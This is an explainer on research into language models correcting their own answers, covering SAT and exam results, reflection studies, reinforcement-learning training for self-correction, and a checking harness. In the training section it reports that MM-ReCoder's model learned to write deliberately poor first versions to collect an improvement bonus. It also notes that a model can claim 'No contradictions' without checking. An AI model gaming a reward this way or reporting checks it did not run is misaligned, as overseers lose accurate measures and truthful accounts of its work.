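The clearest recent success for self-checking is on SAT, a type of logic puzzle. A SAT problem lists short conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver must set the variables so that every condition holds. Checking a proposed solution only requires going through the conditions, even when finding one takes a long search.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* gave 234 of these problems to five models at temperature 0. After each answer, the researchers sent a second request with the problem and the model's answer, telling the model to test the conditions one by one and correct the answer if any failed. The models had no program or answer key to use. The researchers ran a similar test on expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The fix and break rates below are calculated from the published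 shares of changed answers.

| Model | SAT score (%) | SAT fix rate (%) | SAT break rate (%) | Exam score (%) | Exam fix rate (%) | Exam break rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 50 | 6 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 10 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 58 | 0.7 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 19 | 52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 74 | 0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 12 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 68 | 0.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 17 | 63 |
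| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 97.0 → 100 | 100 | 0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 16 | 27 |

On SAT, the models fixed about half or more of their wrong answers and almost never changed a right one to a wrong one. Exam scores also rose, but mainly because the models had so few right answers to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched away from 17 of its 22 right answers but gained 22 new ones. On a question with six options, a random switch from a wrong answer is right one time in five, so a model could reach fix rates of 10% to 19% without finding any mistakes.

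The researchers also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which covers 23 kinds of reasoning task, to look for what makes a review useful. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each kind for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. Gains from reviewing tended to rise with both ratings, slightly more strongly with ease of verification (a rank correlation of 0.65) than with reasoning (0.54). Averaged over the five models, reviewing raised scores by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and 12.7 on time arithmetic, but lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations. The pattern is loose, though. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, and the raters placed those below the middle for ease of verification.

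Reviewing also helped most models in word games, where there is often no single right move. One exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 in Codenames, where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell by about a tenth. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved, so frequent changes don't necessarily lower scores.

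Some of these gains may come from a weak first prompt. On the open-ended BIG-Bench questions, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", while the later prompts encouraged it to reason. On SAT, only the second prompt asked for step-by-step work. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* illustrates this effect. When GPT-3.5 first answered everyday-knowledge questions without writing out its reasoning, reviewing raised its score from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score it got without review when it reasoned before answering.

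Late reasoning can't easily explain the whole SAT result, because a model that simply tried again would have lost some of its right answers. The very low break rates suggest that the models did test their solutions. But the study didn't compare reviewing with repeated sampling using the same amount of compute. A few lines of code can also test a SAT solution without error, so users hardly need self-checking on the task that suits it best.

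### When the first answer is unreliable

An older study, *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (Li, Yang and Ettinger, 2024), looked at how good the first answers were. GPT-3.5 wrote four independent answers to each question, criticised each one, and then gave a final answer. This raised an automatic quality score from 66.8 to 72.8 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, but lowered hand-checked accuracy from 80.3% to 76.2% on HotpotQA.

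To find out why, the researchers sorted the HotpotQA questions by difficulty and by how many of the candidate answers were right. In a version with ten candidates, some of them planted, reflection stopped helping once about 20% were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. This agrees with the break-even condition, since a model with few right answers has few that reflection could make wrong. Users don't normally know how many candidates are right, so Li and colleagues suggest checking how much the candidates agree. If several samples give the same answer, reflection is unlikely to help.

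How well self-checking works also depends on the form of the answer. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six small and mid-sized models on the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form, letting them review their answers up to five times. In the open-ended form, the models made many useful corrections in the first round or two, but in later rounds they increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. In the multiple-choice form, they kept their right answers and seldom corrected wrong ones. For most individual models, accuracy changed little after the first round, which is a good reason to stop there.

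Multiple choice doesn't always make answers this stable. In the earlier experiment by Jie Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 abandoned about half of its right answers on CommonSenseQA, and the exam break rates reached 77%. The prompt may explain some of the difference. Rahmani and colleagues only asked the model to review its previous responses, whereas Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems.

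Telling a model that its answer was wrong also gives it information. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small models, found small and inconsistent gains from a plain instruction to try again after a wrong answer. Some of those gains came from ruling out one option, which on a yes-or-no question leaves only the correct answer.

### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

In 2024, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* claimed that models can generally correct themselves if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero. Its neutral prompt asked whether the response was the most appropriate one, avoiding words such as "problem", "correct" and "incorrect". With this prompt, average accuracy across six sets of questions rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With a prompt that asked for problems, GPT-4 lost 8.6 points and Llama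 lost 11.7, so neutral wording helped mainly by avoiding these losses.

The same paper reports much larger gains for some Qwen2.5 models, including an average of 11.7 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. But that model's first answers were oddly poor, scoring 74.5% on GSM8K, compared with 85.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version. If some first answers were cut off or unreadable, that would explain the low score, and a second request would recover many of them without correcting any reasoning. Chen and colleagues later found this effect in other models.

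Later results don't support using a neutral prompt and zero temperature as a general rule. For the open-ended BIG-Bench questions, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* used temperature 0 and told the model not to assume its answer was right or wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still abandoned a quarter of its right answers, although its score rose overall. Reasoning models also loop more often at low temperatures.

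### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself. In the simplest form, the model answers a practice problem, reviews its work and answers again, and a program rewards it if the final answer matches the key.

Training a model to correct itself is hard partly because the model seldom produces a successful correction to learn from. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) found such examples extremely scarce in ordinary training, even when the model was prompted to correct itself. It creates more examples by pairing responses the model has already written.

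*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) uses similar pairs to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The researchers sample many solutions to each problem and pair a wrong one with a right one. The model writes a short explanation of the error, with the right solution as a reference. The researchers then train it on the sequence of wrong solution, explanation, and right solution, but leave the wrong solution out of the training signal so that the model doesn't learn to write mistakes.

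Training can also fail because copying the first answer is often the easiest way to get the reward. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart and then improve it. In one set-up, the model repeated its first version 46.9% of the time and improved only 3.4% of the charts. When the researchers added a small bonus for improvement, the model learned to write terrible first versions. For example, if the reward is the second version's score, from 0 to 1, plus a tenth of any improvement over the first, a model that goes from 0 to 1 gets 1.1, while one that scores 1 both times gets 1.

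*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems. The model first judges its own answer, and writes a second one only if it judges the first wrong. It receives a reward for each correct answer and each correct verdict, plus a bonus for a successful correction. The reward for each turn trains only that turn, so a wrong first answer gets no credit for a later correction. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

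| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, first → final (%) | Llama3-8B, first → final (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 |
| Rewards for a single answer | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 |
| Rewards for two answers, no verdict | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 |

PAG training changed reviewing from slightly harmful to slightly helpful for both models, but most of the improvement was in the first answers. Qwen's final score was 12 points above the untrained model's first answers, and 3 of those points came from correction. For Llama, the gain was 8 points, with 1.6 from correction. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that training helps first answers more than later reflection.

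*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models trained to verify their own solutions judged them much more accurately than models trained only to produce solutions did, and also judged other models' solutions well. Training models only to produce solutions barely improved their ability to judge them, and sometimes made it worse.

The largest gains come from a method that uses correct solutions during training. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, note that a model often can't find the flaw in its own solution, but can when it sees a correct one alongside. So they let one copy of the model see the correct solution and criticise the attempt, and train a second copy to give the same criticism without seeing that solution. After training, the second copy works alone as the checker.

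In one test, Qwen3-8B attempted problems it had rarely or never solved, with up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision in separate requests. The untrained checker's scores kept rising, but accuracy did not improve. On the less difficult maths problems, final accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained checker and 27.4% with the trained one. On science questions the model had never solved in the initial tests, accuracy was 2.1% with the untrained checker and 21.0% with the trained one.

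Wu and Raghunathan tested the checker's advice separately from its verdicts by replacing the verdicts with correct ones from the answer key. The untrained checker's comments raised scores on those maths problems by 5.2 points compared with simply telling the model that its solution seemed wrong, and the trained checker's comments added another 3.2. So even untrained criticism can be useful when there is a reliable way to identify which answers need it.

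They then trained the solver to use the trained checker's feedback. The accuracy of its first answers, before any checking, rose from 23.7% to 31.2%, and its accuracy after 20 rounds rose from 30.4% to 43.3%. Better first answers account for 7.5 points of that 12.9-point rise, and better refinement accounts for the other 5.4. Correction contributed a larger share of the gain than in PAG, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers had chosen problems that the original model got right less than a fifth of the time, so there were few right answers that checking could make wrong.

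The type of training matters too. In the same experiments, training the checker on feedback it wrote itself improved results, but training it to imitate the better-informed copy's feedback did not. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) similarly credits reinforcement learning more than imitation in its review of the wider literature. *ScRPO* (2025) applies the reward only to the reflection, so that the model learns which kinds of analysis lead to a right answer. Still, imitating Tsui's correction traces helped a model fix planted errors.

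An agent can also keep a correction without retraining, by writing down what it learned. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested whether such lessons last when an agent meets the same task again. Of the mistakes the agent repaired, 76.9% stayed repaired at the second encounter and 67.3% through the third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% with plain retrying. These percentages could come from as few as 52 repairs with written lessons and 21 with retrying, so the exact gap is uncertain. The test also repeated the same tasks, which is easier than applying a lesson to a new one.

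### How the ReFlect harness works

After the pilot, Huang moved the checking out of the prompt and into a harness, which handles each problem in four steps.

1. A program classifies the problem by its features, such as a table of figures, a list of logical rules or a request for a code change. It doesn't look at the name of the problem set.
2. The program sends the problem to the matching tool. For competition maths and finance questions, for example, the model writes three short Python programs, the harness runs them, and the most common result becomes the answer.
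3. For three of the seven types of problem, a validator tests the form of the output. It might reject a code change that isn't in the standard format.
4. If the output fails, the harness asks again with stricter instructions. If the tool still can't produce an answer, the harness falls back on a vote among five ordinary answers.

In one AIME problem, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had to count the different numerators that appear when certain repeating decimals are written as fractions in lowest terms, and give the last three digits of the count. Answering directly, it used a shortcut that missed some of the fractions and answered 0. In the harness, it wrote three programs to go through all 9,999 cases. Two printed 392, the right answer, and the third had a bug and printed 776, so 392 won the vote. The harness replaced the model's reasoning with a calculation, without ever finding a mistake in that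 reasoning.

Across six models, the harness averaged 41% to 56%, compared with 25% to 35% for direct answering. These averages leave out SWE-bench, and the last two columns below also leave out ALFRED, the household planning tasks.

| Model | Direct (%) | Harness (%) | Direct, no ALFRED (%) | Harness, no ALFRED (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5 | 48.0 | 30.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.1 | 41.3 | 32.7 | 42.9 |
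| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.3 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.2 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0 | 46.5 | 38.8 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.1 | 56.4 | 33.5 | 58.4 |

### Where the harness's gains come from

On ALFRED, scores rose from 0–5% to 34–49%. The model proposes five plans, and a 212-line program written for these tasks tests whether each action is possible at that point in the plan. The program is a good example of an external check, but it only works for household plans of this kind. Excluding ALFRED, Llama's gain falls from 11 points to about 5, and Qwen does slightly worse with the harness than without it. The Claude models still gain 20 to 25 points.

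The SWE-bench scores rose from 0% to between 82% and 87%, but they are little evidence that the model fixed bugs. A patch gets full marks if it is in the right format, changes a code file and adds valid Python. Nobody ran the projects' tests, so a correctly formatted patch that added a single comment to a Python file would score 100%. The harness's validator rejects badly formatted patches, so it enforces much of what the score measures.

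Huang also ran the harness without these two purpose-built tools. Averaged over all six problem sets, Llama scored 28.2%, compared with 26.1% when answering directly, and Qwen scored 29.7%, compared with 29.3%. With the tools, both models scored about 49%. The paper's lowest cost figure, $0.36 per 100 correct answers, is for the version with the tools and counts well-formatted patches as correct.

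Qwen's score fell slightly on QASPER and further on two other sets, from 78% to 68% on ProofWriter and from 82% to 74% on FinQA. Those two sets had 50 problems each, so the net losses were five answers and four, which could be chance. Qwen's high starting accuracy may also explain the losses. Across the six models, the harness fixed an average of 25.1% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. If those rates applied everywhere, the harness would lower any score that started above 77%, and Qwen started above that on both sets.

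The most striking result was Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from 34% to 96% on ProofWriter. The harness includes a program that applies the logical rules mechanically, but that program settled only 9 of the 50 problems, all correctly. The language model answered the other 41, so most of the rise must come from how the harness prompts the model and combines its answers. The rise also suggests that the direct score of 34% badly understated what Sonnet could do.

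This complicates Huang's conclusion that weaker models gain most. The paper measures weakness by the direct score, which ranks Sonnet 4.5 well below Qwen2.5-72B. The gain is the harness score minus the direct score, so anything that accidentally lowers the direct score also makes the gain look larger.

Running code doesn't guarantee a right answer either. An earlier version of the harness used Python for AIME and FinQA, and Huang ran it three times on the same problems. Llama gave the same wrong answer all three times on 30.6% of the problems it got wrong, compared with 21.4% when it answered directly. If the model misreads the question when it writes a program, running the program again will reproduce the error.

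The pilot's scoring problem also exaggerated that version's lead over direct answering, which shrank from 13 points to 2.4 after Huang corrected the FinQA scoring and averaged three runs. The version's own score changed little, from 28.0% to 29.3%. The old scorer probably extracted numbers printed by a program more reliably than numbers inside a paragraph.

### A structured record that stayed empty

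Huang's first harness was more ambitious. It kept a structured record of the model's goals, assumptions, evidence and decisions, and linked each entry to the ones it depended on. For example, if an agent misread a table and assumed that revenue had grown by 15%, the harness was supposed to withdraw that assumption and every conclusion based on it once later evidence contradicted it. It could also return to a saved checkpoint or try several routes.

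After each step, the model received a separate request to extract entries for the record from its own text. It extracted no evidence on 84% of problems. The harness therefore had almost nothing to inspect. It ran its inspection on 5% of steps, and no problem reached the final stage, in which the harness consolidates a verified answer.

The design scored 15.0% with the pilot's scorer, the same as direct answering. The best of the later versions that Huang groups with it reached 18.7%, but those versions had dropped the inspection and correction steps. Huang suggests that stronger models might fill in the record but didn't test this. The experiment used only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

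### Turning "no contradictions" into a real check

A model can write "No contradictions with earlier steps" without checking those steps, and the pilot's checklist doesn't include an action for when there is a contradiction. A better checklist would require the model to write something a program can test and specify an action for each kind of failure.

*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes a comparable case in robotics. Robot procedures improved over several rounds of practice, and many of the changes replaced an assumption with an explicit check. For example, a closed gripper may be empty, so the revised procedure lifts it slightly to check that it is holding the object.

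In the theatre task, a small case serves as the test lift. At the checkpoint, the model records each figure with its formula and inputs: 20 rows, a price of $5, 190 seats from *n*(*n* − 1)/2, and takings of $950 from the seats and the price. It also adds up the seats in a three-row theatre by hand, getting 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A program then runs four tests.

| Test | Result | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|
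| Every calculated figure has a formula and inputs | Pass | Request the missing entries once, then stop |
| Each formula gives the recorded figure | Pass | Correct the figure and recalculate what depends on it |
| No quantity has two different values | Pass | Withdraw both values and redo that step |
| The formula gives the right number for the small case | Fail: 3 seats instead of 6 | Withdraw the formula and everything that depends on it |

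The faulty working passes the third test, which is the closest to the old checklist item. Only the small case exposes the error. The program removes the 190 seats and the $950 but keeps the number of rows and the price. It then sends a new request with the question, the entries it kept and a report that the formula gave 3 seats where the rows add up to 6. If the model switches to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, the small case passes, and the answer becomes 210 seats and $1,050. If two retries fail, the program returns the problem as unresolved instead of passing on $950.

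An empty record fails the first test, so this design can't stop working without anyone noticing, as Huang's structured record did. The model also has much less to do, since it only has to list a few figures.

If the model works out the small case with the same faulty formula, it will record 3 seats as the expected answer and the test will pass. A person could avoid this by writing the two lines of code that add up the rows, or by asking for the small case in a separate request before the model has chosen a formula. One case may also be too few. The formula 2*n* correctly gives 6 seats for three rows, but it gives 8 for four rows instead of 10.

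For questions about documents, the model could quote the passage that supports its answer, and a program could confirm that the passage appears in the document. This would catch an invented quotation but not a real one that the model misread. Tayal and colleagues point out that external checks work only where there is a reliable way to judge the answer, and that they add delay and extra software.

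Someone limited to a single prompt can still use part of the idea by asking the model to try its formula on two small cases, write out both results, and discard the formula if either is wrong. This gives the model a specific comparison to make. But the model may skip these steps, as Llama mostly did with the checklist in the pilot.

The four-test design is untested, so anyone using it should first try it on answers known to be right or wrong and count how many of each it passes.
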